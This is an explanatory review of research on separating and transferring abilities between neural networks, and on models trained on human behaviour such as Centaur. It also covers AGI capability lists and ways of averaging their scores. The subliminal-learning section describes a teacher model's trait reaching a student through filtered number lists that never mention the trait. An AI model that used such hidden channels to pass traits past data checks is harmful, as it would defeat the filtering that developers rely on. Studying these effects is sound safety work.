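Suppose a base model has just three weights, (2, 5, 1), and fine-tuning on X-rays changes them to (5, 5, 2). The task vector is the difference, (3, 0, 1). Adding it to the base with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0.5 the weights move half as far, to (3.5, 5, 1.5), and with λ = −1 they move the full distance in the opposite direction, to (−1, 5, 0). Suppose fine-tuning the same base on French gives (2, 9, 0), so the French vector is (0, 4, −1). Adding both vectors to the base gives (5, 9, 1). The first weight matches the X-ray model and the second matches the French model. But the third is 1, while the X-ray model has 2 and the French model has 0, and this mismatch may harm both skills.

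Ilharco and colleagues tried subtraction on CLIP, a family of networks that match pictures with captions, using eight tasks that included recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite images. In the strongest network they tested, subtracting a task's vector cut accuracy on that task from an average of 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, their control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random weight changes of similar size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. The small loss on ImageNet may therefore come from changing the weights at all, rather than from anything the tasks share.

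The method also worked on the language model GPT-2 Large. The researchers fine-tuned it to produce toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary encyclopedia text almost as well as before.

These are fairly clean examples of causal separability, but one control task can't show that every other ability survived. Similar tasks are harder to separate. Adding the vector for handwritten digits can improve a network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers, so subtracting it would probably reduce that accuracy. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that subtraction may have unintended effects on the remaining abilities. Gaining a skill can also weaken existing ones. In the weakest of the three CLIP networks, fine-tuning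 on a single task lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to an average of 48.2% across the eight tasks. In the strongest, it fell by only about three points.

Adding several vectors to one network causes some interference. Ilharco and colleagues compared the combined networks with separate networks, each fine-tuned on a single task. Networks with two added vectors reached 98.9% of the separate networks' accuracy on average. The best network with all eight vectors reached 91.2%, so it could still do all eight tasks reasonably well.

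The researchers suggest that interference is low because the vectors are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the X-ray and French vectors, it is −1 / (√10 × √17), or about −0.08. But near-right angles are weak evidence that two skills have nothing in common, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The exceptions are more informative, such as the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which pointed in noticeably similar directions. All three tasks involve reading digits.

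Some vectors can also be split. Ilharco and colleagues wanted a network to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive without training it on labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, subtracted the vector for predicting Amazon text, and added the one for predicting Yelp text. In the smallest network they tried, this gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% from fine-tuning on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1% from fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. Judging a review therefore seems partly separable from knowing how reviews on a particular site are written, although the gain was small.

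All these networks shared a base model. A task vector can't even be added to a network with a different architecture, because the weights don't match up. The experiments therefore show only that a skill can move between closely related networks.

### A thin layer over an older ability

Low accuracy after a subtraction could mean that a network has lost a skill or merely stopped using it. Similarly, a gain after fine-tuning could mean that the training built a new ability or only redirected an old one. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this in small networks whose original abilities they knew.

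One such network could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, and in some of the training data the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every training string has two more b's than a's, for example, the network could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and add 2. Both methods give the right answers during training, but on a string with four a's and one b, the second gives 6 instead of 1.

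Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually made a minimal change of this second kind, which they called a *wrapper*, to an existing ability. They could often remove the wrapper by deleting a few weights or units. The network then returned to its old task and could no longer do the new one. A few steps of further fine-tuning on some of the original data also brought the old ability back. A language model trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly.

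Fine-tuning let the network give the number of b's in strings like those it had trained on, but this new ability depended entirely on counting a's. Removing the wrapper leaves the counting intact, while removing the counting leaves the wrapper with no useful number to add 2 to. So only the old ability can work on its own. If medical training worked like this, much of the doctor's skill at diagnosis would consist of new ways to use abilities she already had.

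The finding also implies that, in the subtraction experiments, a network that scores 19% after losing a task vector may still contain most of what it needs for the task. Similarly, someone who hasn't spoken French for twenty years may recover it in a week. Researchers would have to measure how quickly the network relearns the task to find out how much it kept.

Jain and colleagues mostly used artificial tasks, and trained in small steps on tasks for which the base model already had relevant abilities. Longer training, or training on a task unlike anything the base model had learned, might produce an ability that is more than a wrapper around existing ones.

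### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A network can also acquire a trait from another network's output, without anyone copying weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a strange case, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to choose cats, although none of its training examples mentioned them.

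Cloud and colleagues found that this generally worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point should help. A very small network illustrates the idea. Suppose its output for numbers is 2u + v, its liking for cats is u, and both weights start at 1, so the number output is 3. Making the teacher like cats more raises its u to 2, which also raises its number output to 5. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to output 5. Gradient descent moves u twice as far as v, because u has twice the effect on the output, and stops at u = 1.8 and v = 1.4. The student's liking for cats has therefore risen from 1 to 1.8. A different network might use separate weights for the number output and the liking for cats, and training it to output 5 would then leave its liking for cats unchanged.

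A later experiment shows that a shared base helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal, and how much more likely those students typically were to name it than their own matched controls.

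| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 |

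Even the small effects were very unlikely to be due to chance. But a trait that transfers easily to a copy of the teacher is mostly lost when the student is a different model.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transfer was weak or absent when this set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 12.9% when the instruction was missing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so the effect doesn't occur only with LoRA.

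A skill may transfer between models the same way as a liking for cats. Dong, Liu and colleagues (*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, 2026) fine-tuned a teacher model on school mathematics problems, then had it generate only numbers. Student models that trained on more of these numbers did better at school and competition mathematics. Shuffled numbers, and other numbers in the same format, had less effect. The students may already have been able to solve many of the problems, in which case the numbers led them to use an ability they had. Dong and colleagues also gave teachers several traits at once and found that the traits competed instead of simply adding up, much as task vectors interfere with one another.

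These results count against the idea that each ability has its own place in a network. The students trained on number lists, but they also changed in a way that seemed unrelated to the lists. Someone who tested only their number lists would have missed the change.

### Finding the same direction in a different model

Task vectors need matching weights, and subliminal learning works best between copies. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both restrictions by working with *activations*, the numbers that a network's units pass along while it processes an input. Their *Master Key Hypothesis* is that an ability corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, and that a fairly simple mapping can find the matching direction in another network. The method has three steps:

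1. Run a source model on some questions with and without the ability switched on, for example by asking it to reason step by step or to give only the answer. The average difference in activations is the direction.
2. Run the source and target models on the same questions, and find the linear mapping that best predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Use the mapping to convert the direction, and push the target's activations that way while it answers new questions.

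Suppose the direction in the source model is (2, 0), and the mapping adds 3 to the target's second number for every 1 added to the source's first number. The converted direction is then (0, 6). The two models don't need the same number of weights or units, and nobody has to train the target.

Some transfers raised scores substantially. A direction for step-by-step reasoning, taken from the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen1.5, raised the 7-billion-weight version's score on a set of competition problems from 8.0% to 20.1%. Without the direction, asking the smaller model to reason step by step gave 17.9%. In another test, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between a small Qwen3 base model and its further-trained version and applied it to a larger base model. The larger model's score on one mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its own further-trained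 version. That version was a weak comparison, though, because the further-trained small model scored 75.6%.

Some transfers clearly failed. When the researchers moved a general mathematics direction from the larger Qwen3 model to the smaller one, the smaller model's score on the same test fell from 52.3% to 49.5%. Moving a direction for step-by-step reasoning from the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's gemma-2 to the 2-billion-parameter version only raised the smaller model's score on school mathematics from 5.8% to 9.5%.

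The most revealing transfer went the other way, from the 2-billion version to the 9-billion version. The smaller model scored 13.3% on the same school problems even when asked to reason step by step. Yet a direction taken from it raised the larger model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%, close to the 66.6% that the larger model reached when asked to show its reasoning. The smaller model couldn't have supplied an ability it barely had. The direction acted more like a request to reason step by step, which the larger model could already do.

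Balasubramanian and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, saying that their method brings out abilities that are dormant in the target model but can't introduce absent ones. This limits what their experiments show about portability, because the target must already have the ability. Most of the reported transfers were also between models of the same family, which tend to have similar training, though preliminary tests across families showed gains too.

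### Office work that improved programming

Some training changes far more than the skill being practised. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained an open model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model first learned from 3,000 successful attempts by another model, then practised on its own and was rewarded for each requirement it met.

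| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of the training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks that use many software tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (giving the right commands to software tools) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Ritchie and colleagues think that office work and programming draw on four shared abilities: choosing the right next goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, remembering the original requirements, and checking the result. In one task, the untrained model had to work out how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. It divided clicks by visits and got rates above 100%. It noted that this was odd, but carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a programming task, the untrained model moved some functions but didn't check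 whether other parts of the program still referred to their old location. The trained model searched for these references and fixed them. It also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its programming attempts, compared with 37.5% for the untrained model.

Like the old horizontal faculties, these four abilities apply to any material. If they explain the improvement, then "office work" and "software engineering" are poor choices for a list of abilities, because much of each consists of the same four. That explanation would also fit Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements, since long projects probably exercise more of these shared abilities than brain-training games do.

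The evidence that the model improved is stronger than the evidence for why it improved. The researchers chose the four abilities after comparing the two models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model had completed, 77 of which were programming tasks. If the reported scores cover the benchmark's 731 tasks, the trained model solved about 42 more than the untrained one, so it must also have failed about 35 that the untrained model had solved. Examining those failures might show whether the same training made some habits worse. The experiment trained only one model, once, and didn't strengthen any of the four abilities separately. General persistence or skill with software tools could explain part of the gain.

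Improvement doesn't spread to every ability, either. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 language models on conversations with people who wanted emotional support. Models that did well on objective tests were often poor at knowing when not to give advice. On a ten-point scale for this, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than the earlier GPT-4.1, although its average across all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, so it could hold back but usually didn't unless told to. Other language models did the scoring, and their ratings agreed only weakly with people's, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

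In a hospital, a model that had learned to check its work on spreadsheets might also check prescriptions more carefully, but it might still give a frightened patient a list of recommendations instead of comforting them.

### Which kinds of separability these experiments support

| Experiment | Statistically separable | Causally separable | Portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting and adding task vectors | Not tested | Largely, for dissimilar tasks | Yes, between networks with the same base |
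| Removing wrappers | Not tested | In one direction: the older ability survives without the newer | Not tested |
| Subliminal learning | Not tested | No, since training on numbers changed other traits | Mostly into copies of the teacher, and weakly elsewhere |
| Moving directions between models | Not tested | Not directly tested | Yes for the switch, but not for an ability the target lacks |
| Training on office work | Not tested | No, if each kind of work counts as one ability | Not tested |
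| Comparing models on emotional support | Yes, in part | Not shown by differences between models | Not tested |

Every transfer in the table ran from one neural network to another, usually a closely related one, and none moved an ability out of a human brain. Aligning activations looks like the most promising way to do that, because it doesn't require matching weights. But it would need recordings of the doctor's brain detailed enough to identify the right direction, and a machine that could already do most of what that direction was supposed to bring out.

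## Models trained on records of human behaviour

Nobody can yet record a doctor's brain in that much detail, but recording what people do is easy, and psychologists have done so for decades. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used such records to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what a person in a psychology experiment will choose next. This is closer to a transfer from people to a machine than the experiments between networks are, because Centaur learned from human behaviour.

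### How Centaur works

Centaur's training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambling games, memory tests and tasks in which people learn to sort things into categories. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as text, so that each document contains one participant's whole session.

The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights. The researchers used a version of LoRA, which keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For example, a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights. LoRA adds a side path that reduces the 1,000 numbers to 8 and expands them again, which takes only 16,000 weights. Across the whole model, the researchers added about 105 million weights, or 0.15% of Llama's size. They trained these weights to predict people's choices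 but not the instructions around them.

Centaur's fine-tuned additions, like those of other models, do nothing without their base model, and how well they work depends on how good that model is. When the researchers gave the same training to a smaller Llama with 8 billion weights, it predicted people's behaviour well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in unfamiliar ones.

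### How well it predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, Centaur receives the session so far and assigns a probability to every option. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. If a model assigns 80% to the option chosen first and 45% to the option chosen next, its score is (0.22 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.51, the same as if it had assigned 60% both times. The table shows this equivalent constant probability in brackets after each score.

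| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| The story around a familiar game | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A third option in a two-option game | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | No comparison |

When tested on new people, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but some of these comparisons were uneven. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices in the prompt. In the three-option game, the specialised model's parameters came from a game with two options, and it did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Still, Centaur did well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a familiar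 game, and it beat Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. In *Centaur*, a preprint of the study, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) also looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments during its original training, and found none.

Predicting one choice at a time is easier for a model than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the person's real choices keep its errors from building up. So the researchers also let Centaur continue from its own choices. In a game with two slot machines, its average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) also tested Centaur as a stand-in for human participants. They don't think it has yet done for psychology what the program AlphaFold did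 for predicting the shapes of proteins.

### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people playing a *two-step game*. In the spaceship version, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so slowly changes during the game.

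For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's activations at the same point in the game, then tested it on scans they hadn't used for fitting. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. The correlation peaked at about 0.37, which means the predictions explained about 14% of the variation in brain activity. In a second test, which used scans of five people reading short sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

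The first result suggests that Centaur's activations contain some of the same information as the players' brains, such as whether the last choice was rewarded. Two systems can contain the same information but process it differently, so the result doesn't show that Centaur makes decisions the way people do.

### Prediction without human limits

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But Centaur could learn to predict that pattern if it were in the training data, and Orr and colleagues cite tests by Bowers and colleagues in support. Centaur was much worse at predicting an artificial player (35% correct) than at predicting people (64%), but this reflects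 its training data and doesn't show that it couldn't have learned to predict the artificial player.

Centaur also lacks some human limits that shaped the behaviour it predicts. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that people can hold only three or four items in mind at once, and lose them unless they keep attending to them. Centaur has the whole session in its prompt, where nothing fades. It may still predict that a person will forget something without forgetting it itself.

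Response times raise a similar problem. According to Hick's law, people take longer to choose when they are less certain. A choice between two options has an uncertainty of 1 bit if each is equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if one has a 90% chance. Binz and colleagues calculated this uncertainty from Centaur's probabilities and used it to predict nearly four million response times. The formula accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% using Llama's probabilities and 77% using those of the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this mostly repeats the earlier finding, because the uncertainty is calculated entirely from the predicted choices. Centaur's own speed depends on the computer it runs on, not on how hard a person would find the choice.

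Another difficulty is that people and Centaur did different versions of the experiments. In a go/no-go task, people have to respond quickly to one signal and hold back at another, and they make mistakes because it is hard to stop a movement in time. Centaur gets a written account of the signals and has no movement to stop. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has tested people on the written versions to see how much of the behaviour depends on the original setting.

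### Scoring how human-like Centaur is

Da Pelo and colleagues propose a framework, LAPITHS, that separates how well a system matches human behaviour from how far it works as people do. They applied it to Centaur's performance on the two-step game and combined three scores between 0 and 1. "Structure" measures whether the system uses the mechanisms that a theory of human learning describes, "generality" measures how many kinds of ability it covers, and "match" measures how closely its behaviour resembles people's:

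0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × match = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

The structure score is low because Centaur met only one of four requirements. It keeps information available between a choice and its outcome, but it doesn't have a human-like limit on memory, update its weights after each reward, or explicitly calculate a rocket's value from its chances of reaching each planet.

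Much of the overall score follows from how the framework defines human-likeness. A system that played the game perfectly by a method people don't use would still get a low score for structure. That is reasonable for judging whether Centaur explains how people play, but not for judging whether it can play. Millière and Rathkopf's warning about mechanistic chauvinism applies to the second use. The requirement to update weights also leaves out in-context learning, which lets Centaur adjust its choices during a game.

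Da Pelo and colleagues also tested five general-purpose language models that had no training on Psych-101. They scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the two-step game, not far behind Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But these models had access to which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which human players couldn't know. When the researchers withheld this information from two of them, their scores worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 for tossing a coin. The small gap between the general-purpose models and Centaur is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's training on Psych-101 added little. The researchers withheld nothing from Centaur, so the test doesn't show how it would score with less information about the task.

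Their experiment on brain activity has a similar weakness. General-purpose models produced activity patterns for 14 brain regions that correlated with people's at up to 0.93, but the instructions included an example of such a pattern. Suppose three regions usually have activity levels of about 5, 3 and 1. A system that always answers "5, 3, 1" will get a high correlation across regions without predicting how activity changes from one choice to the next. Centaur's lower correlation came from the harder task of predicting those changes within each region. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the figures aren't directly comparable, but their result is still a useful warning that a high correlation with brain data can be easy to get.

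### Decoys and tools

Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues say that today's AI systems are decoys at best, and their criticism would apply to Centaur too. A wooden duck fools real ducks because it copies what they can see from a distance. Similarly, a system could match people on whatever researchers measure without having anything like a mind.

One way to expose a decoy is to check something its maker didn't copy. Centaur passed some such checks, including the new stories and the third option, so it hasn't just memorised answers. But those checks also covered only choices. The charge that Centaur is a decoy therefore remains plausible as a claim about how it works, even if van Rooij's intractability proof fails.

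Binz and colleagues say that the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule did not, in which people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then wrote a rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability. This rule is easy to understand and fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

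More recent work automates much of this process. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories using participants simulated by Centaur, 25 for each experiment. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories "can generalize to humans". If so, Centaur can be useful for studying people even if it works quite differently from them.

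### Predicting a choice and being able to make it

A model can predict someone's choices without having the ability behind them. Suppose a player in the two-step game picks rocket S, which usually flies to the blue planet. This time it flies to the red planet, where the player gets treasure. A player who plans ahead will switch to rocket C, because it usually flies to the red planet. A player who repeats whatever worked last time will pick S again. If 60% of players in this position repeat S, the model should predict S even though C is the better move. Training a model to predict people therefore rewards it for learning their habits, including those that lead to worse choices.

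Centaur may nevertheless have picked up some ability to plan. When it played the game by itself, some of its sessions looked like pure planning, some like pure repetition and others like a mixture, much as people's do. It could have produced these sessions by planning or by reproducing patterns in how planners' choices follow one another. A researcher could try to tell which by changing each rocket's chances of reaching the two planets and checking whether Centaur's choices changed accordingly. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend settling such questions separately for each capacity, instead of inferring a human-like mind from human-like performance.

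A model trained on the doctor's case notes would have the same problem. If she orders too many scans out of habit, a model that predicts her decisions well will also order too many, unless something in its training shows which scans were unnecessary.

### Whether imitation can exceed its source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a machine trained to imitate people can sometimes do better than the best of them. They trained small language models on the moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models received no rules, ratings or pictures of the board. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data, while the third didn't significantly exceed its limit.

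The improvement depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it assigns to a player making that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable one. Suppose players in a given position find the good move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of four blunders, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the good move 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises this to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90%. Near 0, it is almost 100%.

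Low temperature thus works like a majority vote in which individual errors cancel out. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a perfect imitator can't beat the best player without lowering the temperature, because its results are an average of the players' results. In the chess experiment, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

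A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same blunder, a model run at low temperature makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the third model didn't improve. They found less variety in the moves of its training games, and suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 with random slips added, but that a player rated 1,500 differs from stronger players in more than random slips.

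Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked at other ways a model can outperform the sources it learned from. They invented a world of facts and had simulated experts write about it. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. A model can also do better than any one expert if the experts write mostly about what they know best, or if it combines facts known by different experts, such as the town where a person was born and the country that town is in.

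A model trained on thousands of doctors' notes might make fewer mistakes than any one of those doctors. It might also do better than specialists outside their own fields, such as a skin specialist assessing a heart problem. It would still repeat mistakes that the whole profession makes. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

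*Reinforcement learning* rewards results instead of resemblance to people. If a move tends to lead to wins, training makes it more probable, whether or not any person has played it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed the previous champion programs. Human skill sets no upper limit on what this kind of training can achieve, but the training needs a reliable way to score results. In chess, the result of each game provides the score. In medicine, a patient may recover for reasons unrelated to the treatment, and it is hard to score how well someone has comforted him.

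Rewarding a model for its results can also make it less like the people whose behaviour it learned from. In the two-step game, training Centaur to collect treasure would teach it to plan ahead every time, which would make it worse at predicting the many players who don't.

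## Lists of abilities compared with performance on whole tasks

Researchers now test AI systems both on separate abilities and on whole tasks, and high scores on separate abilities have been a poor guide to how much work a system can finish. A hospital deciding whether a machine could do the doctor's job could likewise test its recall, inference and ability to read faces, or have it run a ward for a month. If her job consists of using several abilities together, a machine that had all of them and could combine them should do well on the ward too.

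### Two lists of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and his colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how test scores correlate. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or moving parts, a distinction close to the one Turing made in 1950.

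Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, includes working out what other people know. In one question, a shopper picks up a tin of mouldy crisps, and the task is to judge whether the shopper is likely to know the crisps are mouldy.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
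| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model could store anything new for later, a deficit Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Users often compensate by putting whole documents into the prompt, much as someone with H.M.'s injury might rely on a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

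The domains are less separate than the table suggests. Eight of the ten points for working memory require sounds, images or a mixture of media. GPT-4 got both points for remembering text and none of the other eight, but it couldn't see or hear, so its score of 2 is a poor measure of its memory. It loses points in three places in the table for the same missing ability. Hendrycks and his colleagues accept that their tests often measure several abilities at once. Understanding a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory.

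Their website still listed only these two models in August 2026, although developers had released much stronger ones by then. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the same table. The 57% therefore measures a model from 2025, not current AI.

The other list, from Google DeepMind, appears in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It proposes eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the others at once. The list describes what a system can do without specifying how.

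DeepMind's protocol has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a separate score for each faculty instead of a single total.

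Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores below the human median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. The same is probably true of people, and few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would be. A machine could fall below the median on some faculties and still be more well-rounded than most of the people it was compared with.

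The three profiles in DeepMind's paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) said in a blog post of the same name that tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), by another group, compares six newer models on its own list of eight dimensions. The models' profiles had similar shapes, and five of the six scored highest on general knowledge. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only a little better than the rest at knowledge and language, but it scored 4.25 on planning, against 2.37 for the runner-up. Planning therefore varied a good deal between models with similar knowledge, as one would expect if the two are partly separable statistically.

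### How to combine the scores

To get a single score from a list of abilities, researchers have to decide how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and his colleagues add up the points, which is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system look general while failing completely at something essential.

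Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. There are three common ways to average these scores:

- The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is about 72.
- The harmonic mean, which divides 10 by the sum of 1/score, is 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50.

All three belong to one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the generalised mean is

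M_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The mean is arithmetic at p = 1, harmonic at p = −1, and geometric in the limit as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more the weakest score counts. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58 (an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper gave GPT-5 one more point).

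The stricter averages also change which improvements matter. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for storing memories but is otherwise the same.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine scores of 90 and one of 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 61 | 55 | about 50 |

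The same improvement adds 3 points on one scale and nearly 40 on another. But the 16 in the middle row is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and GPT-5's list has one, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on which number he picks, and no test of GPT-5 could show which is right. If he had counted a zero as 1 out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 39, and its overall score about 36 instead of 24.

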